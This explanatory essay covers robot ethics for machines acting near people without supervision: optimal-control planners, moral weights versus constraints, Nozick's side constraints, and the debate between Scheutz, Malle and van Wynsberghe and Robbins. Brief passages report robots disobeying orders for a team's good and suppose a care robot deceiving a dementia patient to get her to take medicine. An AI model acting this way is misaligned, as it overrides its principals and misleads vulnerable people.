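# Moral constraints on robots that act near people without supervision

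## What a robot near people decides when no one supervises it

An unsupervised robot senses its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out while no person approves or watches each choice. Driverless taxis, some robots that help older people and some weapons work this way. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2020) defines robots as physical machines that exert force on the world, typically through parts such as a gripper or a turning wheel, which includes driverless cars. Many factory robots repeat a fixed script with almost no sensing and have little to choose.

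An unsupervised robot's software usually carries out a task, such as reaching an address or delivering a meal, within limits of cost, speed and technical performance. One question in robot ethics, a field that draws on philosophy, engineering and law, is whether the software should also account for how its choices affect people.

Most decisions a robot makes near people without supervision are small. As a driverless car approaches a crossing where a pedestrian stands at the kerb, its software sets how hard to brake before anyone knows whether the pedestrian will step out. When an older woman refuses a tablet that a care robot has reminded her to take, the robot can repeat the reminder, drop the matter or notify a nurse. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. If such a weapon is circling above a road and detects a truck that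 partly matches a target description, its software either starts an attack or keeps circling.

Most robots that assist the elderly never face a life-or-death decision, as an article in Scientific American points out, but people will still want them to act in ways that seem fair or kind. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, make a similar point about cars. They group following distance and the space a car leaves for a pedestrian on the corner with the unavoidable crash, because in each case the car's movement reflects priorities that programmers gave it.

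A robot that can ask a person for help is still unsupervised in every decision it does not refer to that person. Suppose a driverless car meets a closed road, stops, and sends a question to a remote operator, who picks a detour. The operator chose the detour, but the software determined that the situation called for help and set every speed and distance before and after. By contrast, an operator who must confirm every target before a weapon fires does supervise its attacks, even if the weapon flies itself to the area.

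A stop button is not enough for supervision either. Every autonomous vehicle that Gerdes and Thornton knew of had a "big red button" that returned control to the driver. The button gives the driver final authority, but a driver who has been reading has only seconds to notice the danger, understand it and steer. Gerdes and Thornton ask whether a car should hand back control at all when it predicts an imminent collision.

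### How a planner picks an action

The part of a robot's software that compares possible movements and picks one is the planner. Many planners work by optimal control, a method that engineers first developed for rockets. The designer writes an objective function, a quantity that the planner makes as small (or as large) as possible. Gerdes and Thornton give one for a car that should follow a path without jerking the wheel:

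J = C₁ · Σ e(i)² + C₂ · Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

Here e(i) is the car's predicted distance from the desired path at moment i, and δ is the steering angle. The first sum grows as the car strays from the path, and the second grows as the steering changes. C₁ and C₂ weight the two sums, so a larger C₂ makes the car steer more gently but drift a little more. Nothing in this function refers to people. The planner also works within performance limits set by the task, the hardware or the business, such as engine power or turning radius.

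A hospital delivery robot shows what changes when something does. The robot carries medicines from the pharmacy to a ward by one of two routes, a 60-metre corridor crowded with patients or an empty one of 150 metres. Its motors allow 1.5 metres per second. (The figures are illustrative.)

The short corridor takes 40 seconds and the long one takes 100, so if the planner minimises only time, the robot drives through the crowd in the short corridor at full speed.

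Now the hospital adds a speed limit of 0.75 metres per second wherever the sensors detect people. The short corridor then takes 80 seconds, still less than the 100 seconds for the long route, so the robot takes the same route more slowly. Contact with a patient may be gentler, but the planner doesn't count it when choosing a route. With a limit of 0.5 metres per second, the short corridor would take 120 seconds and the robot would take the long route, but only because the crowd had made the short one slower.

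Next the hospital keeps the 0.75 limit and adds a moral weight, a cost attached to harm to people that the planner trades against other costs. Suppose the robot jostles a patient on one in twenty trips through the short corridor and practically never in the long one. The objective function becomes

J = T + w · p

where T is travel time in seconds, p is the probability of jostling someone, and w is the number of seconds of delay that the hospital treats as equal to one jostled patient. At w = 200 the short corridor costs 80 + 10 = 90, and the robot still takes it. At w = 600 it costs 80 + 30 = 110, and the robot goes the long way. The choice flips at w = 400.

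Finally, the hospital replaces the weight with a moral constraint, a limit on what the robot may do to people that holds however much breaking it would help the task. The planner must reject any route with more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of jostling a patient, so it rules out the short corridor before comparing travel times.

The planner with a weight of 600 and the constrained planner choose the same route until something lengthens the trip through the long corridor. If cleaners close part of that corridor and a detour brings the trip to 160 seconds, the weighted planner sends the robot back among the patients. The constrained planner takes the detour, and would do so even if the detour were ten times as long.

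| What the planner works with | Short corridor | Long corridor | Route | Route if the long corridor takes 160 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 40 | 100 | Short | Short |
| Time, speed limit | 80 | 100 | Short | Short |
| Time, speed limit, weight of 200 | 90 | 100 | Short | Short |
| Time, speed limit, weight of 600 | 110 | 100 | Long | Short |
| Time, speed limit, moral constraint | Forbidden | 100 | Long | Long |

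A constraint that banned any chance of contact would keep the robot from moving, since somebody can always step out of a doorway, so a person has to decide what chance of contact is acceptable. Delay can also hurt patients. If the robot is carrying a drug for someone in cardiac arrest, a long detour is itself a harm, and a constraint that covers only jostling doesn't account for it.

Leaving patients out of the objective function gives them an effective weight of zero. An observer can also infer weights from a robot's behavior. A robot that accepts a one-in-twenty chance of jostling someone to save 20 seconds behaves as if w were below 400. *Ethics2vec* (2025) turns this inference into a general method for control laws, the rules that convert what a machine senses into what it does. The method treats a control law, whether hand-written or derived from standard control theory, as the best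 solution to some weighted sum of ethical criteria and calculates which weights would fit. That assumption suits a robot that trades one cost against another. For a robot under a constraint, the method would give only a lower bound on w, which would rise with every longer detour the robot accepted.

### Goals and side constraints

The distinction between a weight and a constraint is much older in moral philosophy than in robotics. Its best-known statement is in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which describes two ways to take rights seriously. One, which Nozick called a "utilitarianism of rights", makes respect for rights a goal, so the right act is the one that leaves the fewest violations in the world, weighted by their seriousness. The other treats rights as side constraints, so a person may pursue a goal only through acts that violate nobody's rights. Suppose a mob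 enraged by a crime is killing people and burning a town, and an official could calm it by punishing someone he knows to be innocent. On the first view he should do so if it reduces the total of violations, but on the second he may not. Nozick's reason for side constraints was that people are separate and each has only one life. A person who visits the dentist bears pain for his own later benefit, but no larger being bears the innocent man's loss and enjoys the gain to others.

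Suppose a loose trolley is rolling towards three patients in the hospital, and the robot can stop it only by shoving a fourth aside. A robot that aims to minimise the number of patients struck will shove the fourth. A side constraint in Nozick's sense would forbid this, even to protect the other three. A moral constraint on a robot is weaker, because it only stops the robot from trading what the constraint protects for progress on its task. It does not settle whether the robot should shove one patient to protect three.

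Critics find it paradoxical that a side constraint against killing forbids even the one killing that would prevent three others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* replies on Nozick's behalf that this objection assumes that acts are wrong because of their bad results and that those results can be added up across people, both of which he denied. The article also faults him for never explaining why rights should always override considerations of well-being. Nozick left open whether a constraint gives way when obeying it would bring "catastrophic moral horror".

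He also noticed that someone might imitate a side constraint inside a goal by giving one's own violations an infinite negative weight. He called this "gimmicky" in a footnote that also cited a 1968 textbook on methods for converting a constrained problem into a series of unconstrained ones with penalties. In practice, Gerdes and Thornton explain, a penalty many orders of magnitude larger than the others makes the calculation unstable and can produce rapidly changing or extreme commands. They advise designers to require the car to avoid collisions, however abruptly it has to steer, rather than penalize a collision a million times as heavily as a turn of the wheel.

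### From moral theory to steering commands

That advice is part of work done at Stanford University in the 2010s. In *Incorporating Ethical Considerations Into Automated Vehicle Control*, Thornton, Pan and colleagues (2017) turned moral rules into constraints and consequences into costs, so that one planner could handle both. Philosophers call an ethics of rules deontological and an ethics of outcomes consequentialist. The scheme also borrowed from virtue ethics, which is concerned with good character. According to *Artificial virtuous agents in a multiagent tragedy of the commons* (2022), the vehicle's "role morality", the conduct society expects of something in its position, regulates how heavily each cost and constraint counts. Gerdes and Thornton suggest that an automated taxi might put more weight on its passengers' comfort and an automated ambulance might keep a wider margin around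 pedestrians.

Gerdes and Thornton had two reasons for not relying on costs alone. First, a car that minimised expected injury would, if it had to hit one of two motorcyclists, steer into the one with the helmet, who is likelier to survive, and so would punish people for wearing helmets. The example comes from Goodall's chapter *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020), which first appeared in 2014. Second, the calculation needs facts that a car's sensors often cannot supply. Gerdes and Thornton therefore wrote their rules about collisions, which a car can predict better than injuries. The car should not hit a pedestrian or cyclist. It should not hit another vehicle unless avoiding that would mean hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. It should not hit any other object unless avoiding that would break either of the first two rules. The planner then needs only to tell categories of object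 apart. Goodall also expected a mixture of theories, and pointed to radiation protection, which combines efforts to optimise overall exposure with a dose limit for each individual.

Sometimes no available action satisfies every rule. A planner with only hard constraints would then return no answer, so engineers often use soft constraints. With these, the planner follows every rule when it can. When it can't, it assigns each violation a very high penalty and picks the least bad option. In the hospital, a locked door on the long corridor might leave the robot choosing between waiting where it stands and asking for help.

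Gerdes and Thornton simulated a car on a two-lane road with a shoulder and an obstacle blocking its lane. When they made both lane boundaries hard constraints, the car braked and stayed behind the obstacle, so the two together blocked more of the road for the traffic behind. When they softened the boundaries and set a small penalty for crossing the centre line, as in a passing zone, the car passed the obstacle on the left, though the rule against collisions allowed this only when there was no oncoming traffic. If the left lane was too hazardous, the car could use the shoulder.

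The term "soft constraint" is misleading in this example, because the lane boundary worked as a weight and only the rule against collisions was a true constraint. Stopping would have satisfied every rule, so the car crossed the line to continue its journey. Gerdes and Thornton chose this arrangement on purpose, because human drivers routinely weigh traffic rules against convenience. Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, tested such design choices on a real vehicle at an obstructed road with a double yellow line. Gerdes later took a stricter view of the law. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), he accepts that a car may break a traffic rule only to avoid a collision. Either view can be implemented with the same mathematics. Engineers have since found many other ways to build in constraints, but people still have to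 decide which rules should be constraints.

### What counts as an ethical robot

Whether any of these machines is "ethical" depends on the meaning of the word. James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), sorted machines by the part that ethics plays in their workings:

- An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions help or harm people, whether or not anyone intended it. Even a digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
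- An implicit ethical agent has safety or security built into its design, like a cash machine that checks the balance and caps daily withdrawals.
- An explicit ethical agent identifies ethical information in a variety of situations, applies general principles to it, and works out a reasonable resolution when the principles conflict.
- A full ethical agent does this too, and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do.

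The delivery robot that minimises only time is an ethical impact agent. A speed limit or a constraint makes it an implicit ethical agent. In *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (Robohub, 2015), the roboticist Alan Winfield also classes a robot that halts when a person walks in front of it as implicit. The robot with a moral weight is harder to classify, because a single number for a single kind of harm seems to fall short of what Moor meant by an explicit agent. Yet Winfield counts his own laboratory robot as explicit because it simulates the consequences of each possible next action and chooses among them by safety rules, even though programmers hard-coded those rules and the robot cannot justify its choices afterwards. The term "artificial moral agent" is best reserved for a machine that reasons about right and wrong for itself rather than only following safety rules.

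Moor wanted engineers to aim for explicit agents rather than stop at implicit ones. But he didn't think that being able to make a decision was enough to entitle a robot to make it. A robot might be fully able to choose a person's next meal, and that person could still reasonably prefer to choose it.

"Robot ethics" is also ambiguous. In *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, Peter Asaro (2006) distinguished at least three senses: the ethical systems built into robots, the ethics of the people who design and use robots, and the ethics of how people treat robots. Disputes about unsupervised robots mostly concern the first two, which are easily confused. The constraint in the delivery robot's planner is part of the machine, but somebody at the hospital chose the figure of one in a thousand. For this reason, Asaro wanted to study robots and the people around them as one system. He also warned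 that if society treats robots as moral agents too early, people may escape responsibility for what they do through robots.

The central question is whether an unsupervised robot's software should account for how its choices affect people, in addition to its task and performance limits, and if so, in what form and on whose authority. Some argue that the robot must weigh moral considerations itself, because rules written in advance will not fit every situation it meets. Others hold that careful safety engineering and existing law are enough, so that a driving system, to take Asaro's example, may need no ethical theory. A third view is that people should decide openly, before the robot is put into use, how it distributes risk, as the designers of some planners already do for road users. A fourth view, which comes mainly from the debate over autonomous weapons, is that some decisions, above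 all the decision to kill, must stay with a person however well the machine performs.

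## The view that robots must weigh moral considerations themselves

Some roboticists, psychologists and philosophers think that a robot near people has to weigh moral considerations for itself, because nobody can write down beforehand what it should do in every situation. The fullest argument comes from Scheutz, in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*. Matthias Scheutz, a roboticist at Tufts University, reasons roughly as follows:

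1. Robots make more and more decisions on their own, and some already work among people.
2. Any ordinary situation can become one in which every option, including doing nothing, may harm someone.
3. Designers cannot settle all of these conflicts in advance, because the world is "open" and keeps producing things they did not expect.
4. The software that now chooses robots' actions takes no account of moral considerations, and simple additions will not repair it.
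5. Prohibiting autonomous robots is not realistic.

He concludes that the only way to minimise harm is to build robots that can "detect and resolve morally charged situations in human-like ways".

Hardly anyone disputes that robots are making more decisions, but the claim that any situation can turn into a conflict is harder to assess. In one of Scheutz's examples, a robot vacuum cleaner starts up with a cat on top of it, and the cat jumps off and sprains its ankle. In another, a warehouse robot's safety feature stops it so abruptly when it detects a worker that the worker runs into it and is injured. Both examples show robots doing harm in ordinary settings, but neither is a real conflict. Starting the vacuum cleaner more slowly, for instance, would have prevented the cat's injury without disadvantaging anyone.

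Scheutz gives two examples of real conflicts. In the first, a boy chases a ball in front of a driverless car, which can avoid him only by swerving into a parked car with someone inside. In the second, a bedridden patient in severe pain asks a care robot for medication, but the robot may not give it without consulting a supervisor, whom it cannot reach.

Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, write that classical moral dilemmas are rare in everyday traffic but that trade-offs between values are common. A truck may slow down to let another one overtake, delaying its own delivery, though no regulation requires it. A car may pass a cyclist at a legal distance and still frighten her. Scheutz counts emotional harm as harm, so his claim is plausible almost everywhere, though most of the conflicts it then covers are minor.

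### Why simple additions fall short

Scheutz defends his claim about simple additions by trying them one after another. Suppose a robot follows the rule "in situation S, do A", and A is wrong. An engineer adds a list of forbidden actions. The robot may now stand still, which can also be wrong. The engineer then adds inaction to the list and has the robot choose the best action that is not on it. If every action is on the list, this rule gives no answer. The robot could then choose the action with the highest utility, the score its software assigns to outcomes, but a score designed for the task does not rank harms by severity.

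If the engineer adds moral penalties to the score, the robot needs information about how much harm each action would do, which it often lacks. Gathering that information takes time and may itself endanger people. Ordinary factors such as energy use can also distort the result. The robot might carry a badly wounded person to hospital when the trip uses little energy, but merely call for help when the trip uses a lot.

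The soft constraints in Gerdes and Thornton's planner already cover the case where every option breaks a rule, and a moral constraint can stop the robot from saving energy when doing so would leave the wounded person worse off. Some robot software therefore now takes moral considerations into account. However, in *The Case for Explicit Ethical Agents*, Scheutz (2017) found no cognitive architecture (the overall design of a machine's reasoning) with even rudimentary moral competence. Any planner can also still lack the information or time it needs.

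The remark about prohibition leaves out the options between a ban and a morally competent robot. An operator can confine a robot to a few corridors or have it call a person when it is unsure. Rakow and colleagues propose defining the conditions under which a vehicle may act on a ranking of values that people have given it, and having it hand over control when those conditions no longer hold. Some critics, including Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins, doubt that robots need moral reasoning at all. Handing over fails in Scheutz's two conflicts, because the care robot has lost its wireless connection and the boy is in front of the car before anyone could respond.

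### Can designers settle the conflicts in advance?

The argument depends mainly on the premise that designers cannot settle every conflict in advance. They have good reason to settle the ones they can. Dennis and Slavkovik (2018) prefer machines with built-in ethics, because people can evaluate such a machine's moral choices during development and give assurances about what it will do. They accept explicit moral reasoning as the only option where the setting is unpredictable or too complex.

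In *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006), the philosopher Colin Allen, the ethicist Wendell Wallach and their co-author Smit give a second argument for the premise. They point out that hundreds of engineers contribute to a modern machine, often in different companies, and that each team works on its own components. There may be no person or group that fully understands how the finished system will respond to new inputs. They conclude that as machines work in more settings with less supervision, the machines must be able to assess for themselves whether their options are ethically acceptable.

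This argument combines two problems: engineers may not know how their own software will behave, and they may not know what the robot will encounter. Moral reasoning does little about the first problem, because it adds another component whose effects on the rest of the software are hard to predict. The second problem supports the premise better. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, Wallach limits the argument to this problem. He says designers of simple applications can anticipate every situation and program a response, but a robot likely to meet circumstances they could not anticipate needs some way to evaluate its options.

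A rule can cover events that nobody foresaw. In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) programmed a simulated rescue vehicle that a user sends to fetch a victim, John. On the way it detects another person, Sheila, but a detour to her would make it miss John's deadline. One version of the vehicle earns 100 points for each person rescued and 50 for each person on board, and loses 100 for each death, with further deductions for time and exposure to hazards. It compares its current score with the score it would have just after picking up Sheila, so the points for having her on board can determine its choice before John's death is counted. It makes the detour and misses John's deadline.

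A "dutiful" version makes a detour only if it can still reach its assigned victim in time. It fetches John first and then picks up a third victim, Max. The vehicle detects the conflict while driving, but its programmers had already decided how it would resolve such conflicts. So a conflict supports Scheutz's argument only if no rule written beforehand gives an acceptable answer.

Yale Scientific gives a patient's refusal to take a tablet as an example of a situation that a care robot's designers can anticipate and program for directly. Under a fixed rule, the robot could remind the patient once more after twenty minutes and then notify a nurse, though Michael and Susan Anderson have built a robot that weighs duties in this situation. A fixed rule would also settle Scheutz's case of the patient in pain. He stipulates that the medication is harmless and that the robot knows this, so a doctor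 could leave a standing order allowing one dose whenever the connection fails.

The premise looks true for another of his examples, a driverless military transport vehicle. It is carrying wounded soldiers when others, missing behind enemy lines, call for rescue. A rule against turning back with wounded on board would abandon people a few hundred metres away to spare a passenger with a broken wrist. To follow a rule that compared the numbers of lives at stake, the vehicle would need information about the enemy's strength, and it might have to risk its passengers to get it. How much danger the passengers should bear for the others depends on details that exist only at that moment. Someone or something has to make the judgment then, although a commander could do it if the radio worked.

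### Norms as well as safety features

Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University who often works with Scheutz, starts from ordinary social life instead of emergencies. In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), he describes an iron that switches itself off as the simplest form of machine morality. Robots need such safety features too, but he thinks they are not enough for a machine that teaches or cares for people. People behave in too many ways for programmers to prepare a response to each. Humans can deal with one another because they infer what others think and want, and because they share norms that make conduct more predictable.

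In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) define a norm as an instruction to perform or avoid an action in a given context, provided that enough members of a community follow it and demand that others do. Queueing for coffee is a norm, but putting milk in coffee is only a common preference because nobody demands that others do it.

Part of Malle's argument is about prediction, but a robot could use norms to predict what people will do without following those norms itself. The part about the robot's own conduct is stronger. A robot that talks loudly beside a sleeping patient or pushes into a queue injures nobody, but people would object to a person who did the same, and a collision sensor will not prevent such behavior.

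Malle also expects robots in the near future to have specific roles in limited settings, which greatly reduces the number of norms each must learn. A robot in a senior home does not need to know how to behave in a kindergarten. This makes his programme more practical, but it also weakens the case for moral reasoning, since designers can write down more of the relevant norms when the role is narrow.

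### What moral competence would consist of

Malle and Scheutz, in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, list five elements of moral competence: a system of norms, a vocabulary for discussing them, the capacity to judge others' actions, the capacity to make moral decisions and act on them, and moral communication. They distinguish this competence from moral agency, so a robot would not need consciousness or metaphysical free will to have it. A robot could also have some of the elements without the others.

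A robot needs more than a list of what is allowed and forbidden, because communities insist on some norms more than others. Malle and colleagues suggest a scale on which 0 means prohibited, 0.5 optional and 1 required. An action that is frowned upon would score higher than one that is forbidden.

When Malle's group asked people which actions were prescribed in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms they mentioned applied to only one of the scenes. A robot therefore has to identify its context from the room, the time of day, the people present and their roles. In 2019, Malle and colleagues considered artificial agents unable to recognise the relations that define a context, such as who is doing what in which role. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark of everyday social skills for household robots, now tests this ability with norms about where a robot may go, what it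 may do at a given hour, how it may use things and how it should treat particular people.

**Resolving conflicts.** *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) describes a standard philosophical approach to conflicts between norms. Each norm gives a partial reason for action, and a person decides what to do, all things considered, by judging how much each norm matters in the situation. Malle and colleagues describe a more mechanical method, in which the robot obeys as many norms as it can and minimises the total penalty for violations, with larger penalties for stronger norms and longer violations. An ordinary planner handles soft constraints in a similar way, but the robot would also work out which norms to include in the calculation.

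**Explaining the choice.** Scheutz reports experiments in which people accepted a robot disobeying orders for the good of the team, as long as it justified doing so. *NoRA* (2026), a test of how models reason about scenes from a first-person view, includes justification in its definition of competence because picking the right action does not prove competence. *LUDIUS* applies a practical version of this standard when two residents make conflicting requests. The robot must name the people affected and propose a compromise, an order of service or a refusal. It fails if it simply carries out one request.

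### Three ways to build it

Allen, Smit and Wallach discussed the main design routes in *Artificial morality* (2005). In a top-down design, people give the robot principles, which may be as general as utilitarianism or as specific as a speed limit. *A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* argues that this route is preferable because people can predict what the machine will do and examine how it decides. But general principles are hard to compute with because the consequences of an action have no natural end. Different principles may also recommend incompatible actions. Allen and colleagues call the result of a constraint-based design "bounded morality", which works as long as each situation fits the constraints the designers predicted.

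In a bottom-up design, the robot learns from examples or feedback. In Robohub's *What should a robot do?* (2014), the engineer AJung Moon describes a pilot study of a delivery robot that needs a lift someone else is using or waiting for. Eight people ranked four possible responses in twelve versions of the situation. If the mail was urgent, they preferred the robot to explain this and ask whether the person was in a hurry. Otherwise they wanted it to give way. The researchers rewarded a learning program for matching these rankings, then had a robot identify which of the twelve versions was closest to its situation and give the preferred response. Because the robot applied answers its designers had already collected, this kind of learning does not by itself solve the problem of unforeseen conflicts.

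Examples can also mislead. In Carnegie Council's *Any progress in building moral machines*, Allen recalls a program that judged it wrong to mash potatoes "violently" to feed one's children. Observation can miss prohibitions, as Malle and colleagues explain, because there is usually nothing to see when people obey them. On a hot beach, a robot would see many people eating ice cream and many queueing for it, and would have to work out that only queueing follows a norm. A robot that learned norms by trial and error would mistreat people before it learned them.

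Hybrid designs start with principles and let the robot revise or extend them. Malle and colleagues consider this the safest and most effective route for the foreseeable future. In their proposal, the robot would begin with the norms of its role and then learn from instruction, observation and disapproval, asking for advice when necessary. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes a different hybrid, in which AI models derive written rules from examples of undesirable situations. The method then amends the rules automatically and places them in the instructions of the model that guides the robot.

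A robot that keeps learning while in use can adapt to situations its designers never considered. But Scheutz himself warns that learning leaves designers with even less control. It also makes advance testing less conclusive. Malle and colleagues accept that some people will teach a robot badly, as some teach children badly, and they trust the community to correct the robot's mistakes. Relying on such correction is easier to accept for a robot that carries mail than for one that lifts patients out of bed.

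## The view that safety engineering and law are enough

Scheutz concluded that only morally competent robots can minimize harm. Opponents reply that engineers already know how to make dangerous machines safe, and that law can keep robots out of places where they would do damage. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) give the fullest version of this reply in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*. They count six reasons that researchers give for building artificial moral agents: such robots are inevitable, and they would prevent harm, win public trust, refuse immoral uses, reason better than people and teach people about morality. They discuss a seventh reason, the growing complexity of robots, under a separate heading.

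### Guards, sensors and restricted use

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reject the argument that robots need moral reasoning because they can hurt people. Lawnmowers and lifts can hurt people too, they point out. Manufacturers put a guard around the mower's blade and a sensor in the lift's door, and people keep chainsaws out of nurseries. If safety is the goal, they would rather call the product a safe robot. They add that calling a robot "moral" encourages users to believe that it cares about them.

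Amanda Sharkey, a robot ethicist, objects to the word "ethical" on similar grounds. According to *Artificial Moral Agents* (Reiter, Norman and colleagues, 2025), she argues that the word does not properly describe a machine's decisions, because a machine does not care about human lives and can only decide as if it did. People shape every robot at some point in its design or training, and Sharkey holds that they cannot pass their responsibility on to it.

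In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan (2021) agree that a toaster only needs to be safe. But they think van Wynsberghe and Robbins offer a false choice between safe machines and moral ones, and describe three kinds of case in which safety is not enough. A robot that only avoids causing harm will not pull anyone out of a river. A robot nurse with too little medicine for its patients has to put one person's safety before another's. A robot designed only for safety might press a patient to take every tablet, although she is entitled to refuse.

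These cases show that people want some robots to do more than avoid injuring anyone, but not that the robots have to do the moral reasoning. A hospital can give a robot nurse a rule for sharing out scarce medicine, and a designer can decide how often a robot may repeat a reminder. Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, suggest building a separate rescue robot for the river. They say the other two cases arise only if people choose to leave robots alone with such decisions.

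The philosopher Alejandro Rosas makes the point more generally in Poulsen, Byford and colleagues' *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019). He writes that a care robot in a limited setting can respond to a patient's needs by following rules of the form "if the facts are p, do x". The rules follow from ethical principles, but only the programmers use those principles. Rosas expects this approach to stop working once robots move freely and learn about every kind of fact, or if people want a care robot to make a patient feel loved.

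Adam Poulsen, who studies care robots, would combine safety features with moral choices. An autonomous wheelchair could let an impatient user take over the steering and speed, out of respect for her independence, but lock her out of the controls whenever she was about to hit someone. Safety is a constraint in this design, and the user's independence counts only within it.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also rely on restricted use to answer the argument from complexity. AlphaGo's designers could not predict its next move, but it could not hurt anyone because all it could do was play the board game Go. Robbins later developed this idea under the name "envelopment". A dishwasher cleans plates inside a closed box, so it cannot strike a bystander as a humanoid robot at the sink might. For driverless cars, the equivalent would be a zone with special road signs and no pedestrians, cyclists or human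 drivers.

Formosa and Ryan object that people outside such zones would still face human drivers, who may be more dangerous than driverless cars. Even inside a zone, one car could break down in front of another, or an animal could get in. Companies have since put driverless taxis on ordinary city streets. They limit where the cars operate but do not keep other people out of those areas, so envelopment only partly protects people from these cars.

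### Moral settings and moral roles

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reject some researchers' argument that moral machines are inevitable because robots will work in hospitals, in homes and on battlefields. They accept that robots will work there but deny that the robots will therefore need moral reasoning. They distinguish between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home is in a morally charged situation, and its trainers make sure that it is gentle and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. A heart monitor in intensive care also works in such a situation without moral reasoning.

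Their main example is Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls and estimates from the caller's speech and breathing whether someone is having a heart attack. Lives depend on its accuracy, but the human operator decides what to do. They also find Scheutz's idea of a morally charged situation too vague. If every machine that might harm someone needed moral reasoning, and harm included the misuse of personal data, an internet-connected kettle would need it too.

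Fabio Fossa, a philosopher among the eight respondents, thinks the Corti example misses the point because Corti only supports a person who does the job. If a machine took over the whole emergency line, it would take over the moral side of the operator's work too. He thinks what matters is whether a task calls for moral judgment when a person does it. Driving does, so he sees three options: forbid driverless cars, build them without regard to the moral side of driving, or build moral limits into how they choose. He prefers to try the last.

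Fossa's test is better than asking how dangerous the setting is, because it distinguishes the kettle from the car. But it doesn't settle who makes the judgment. A person driving past a school judges how fast is too fast, and an engineer can make the same judgment months earlier and store it as a speed limit. Formosa and Ryan point out that nobody can consult a human during emergency braking, but a human can still decide beforehand how the car should respond.

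Several defenders of machine ethics also reject the inevitability argument. Alan Winfield agrees with van Wynsberghe and Robbins that explicit ethical agents are not inevitable. Susan and Michael Anderson would keep machines from acting alone in any area without consensus on the right behaviour. Sison and Redín compare the inevitability argument to saying that governments must use landmines because landmines exist.

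### Trust, misuse and better judgment

The remaining reasons concern benefits that moral machines might bring, such as public trust. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that trust in a robot is really trust in its designers or in the way they developed it, because people feel betrayed when a friend lets them down but only disappointed when an object does. Codes of conduct and certification can support that trust. They also find it inconsistent to say both that robots are too unpredictable to program in advance and that people should trust them.

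Formosa and Ryan concede that moral reasoning could lower trust. For example, a care robot might deceive a patient with dementia for her own good, to get her to take her medicine. Winfield doubts that ethical robots would win more trust and notes that nobody had run the field trials that could settle this. He thinks robots would gain more trust if they could explain themselves. An older person should be able to ask her robot, "what would you do if I fell down?" and get a plain answer.

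To show how hard it is to define misuse, van Wynsberghe and Robbins imagine a car that will not start if the driver has been drinking. A woman who has had a few drinks runs to the car to escape a violent partner, and it will not start. Formosa and Ryan reply that a lock that cannot consider her danger is hardly better than one that could. Their reply has some force, but an emergency override that starts the car and reports its use would also let her escape. It would need no moral reasoning, though drunk drivers could abuse it.

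Winfield also sees a practical danger in ethical robots. He and Dieter Vanderelst made one competitive or aggressive in the laboratory by changing less than a single line of code. The change was easy because a few lines held all the robot's ethical rules. An attacker can also alter a speed limit in software, so this result is a reason to prefer physical safety features, such as a motor too weak to injure anyone, to any rules in code.

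Some researchers also expect machines to be better moral reasoners than people because machines are impartial and don't get tired. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that nobody can call a machine better without a standard of moral truth, and that people who hand over moral decisions may lose the skill of making them. Formosa and Ryan think it is enough to make the smaller claim that a car's software may have time to take moral considerations into account, while a driver with a split second to choose between hitting a tree and hitting a child acts on instinct. But software that just applies a rule its designers debated for a year has the same advantage over instinct.

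The last of the six reasons is that building moral machines teaches people about morality. This supports laboratory research rather than selling the machines. The Andersons say one of their programs found a principle of medical ethics that was implicit in experts' judgments but that nobody had stated. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt that such work reveals much about how people actually reason, because emotion and irrelevant features of a situation strongly influence human judgment.

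### Should moral machines be off the market?

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins conclude that governments should place a moratorium on the sale of robots said to have ethical reasoning skills, so that academics can study the issues while users stay protected. Winfield called this premature in 2019, because the only explicit ethical agents were a few laboratory prototypes. If such machines ever became practical, he would want a public consultation first and then stricter oversight than for ordinary robots.

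A moratorium is also a broader measure than a misleading word requires. If the danger is that buyers will think a robot has feelings, a rule about advertising would address it directly. A moratorium would also take the choice away from buyers who understand what the machine does. The case for a moratorium is stronger where a robot affects people who never chose it, such as the pedestrians around a car, but those people need just as much protection from badly designed robots that are meant to be safe.

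Van Wynsberghe and Robbins are among the few writers who oppose building artificial moral agents. Reiter and colleagues reviewed ten articles on such agents from 2017 to 2024 and found that two opposed building them, one openly supported it and seven took no side. The two opposing articles were by Sharkey and by van Wynsberghe and Robbins.

Sison and Redín's deeper reason for rejecting moral machines comes from Aristotle. A moral agent acts voluntarily, from its own desires and with knowledge of what it is doing and why. A machine gets its goal from the people who wrote its algorithm and can only select the means to reach it. Aristotle also distinguished making things from acting well, and Sison and Redín class machines as instruments for making things. People can judge a machine useful or useless, but praise and blame belong to those who build, own and use it. The computer scientist Joanna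 Bryson reaches a similar conclusion. She argues that people will own robots and be responsible for them, so designers should deliberately keep robots as tools in human service.

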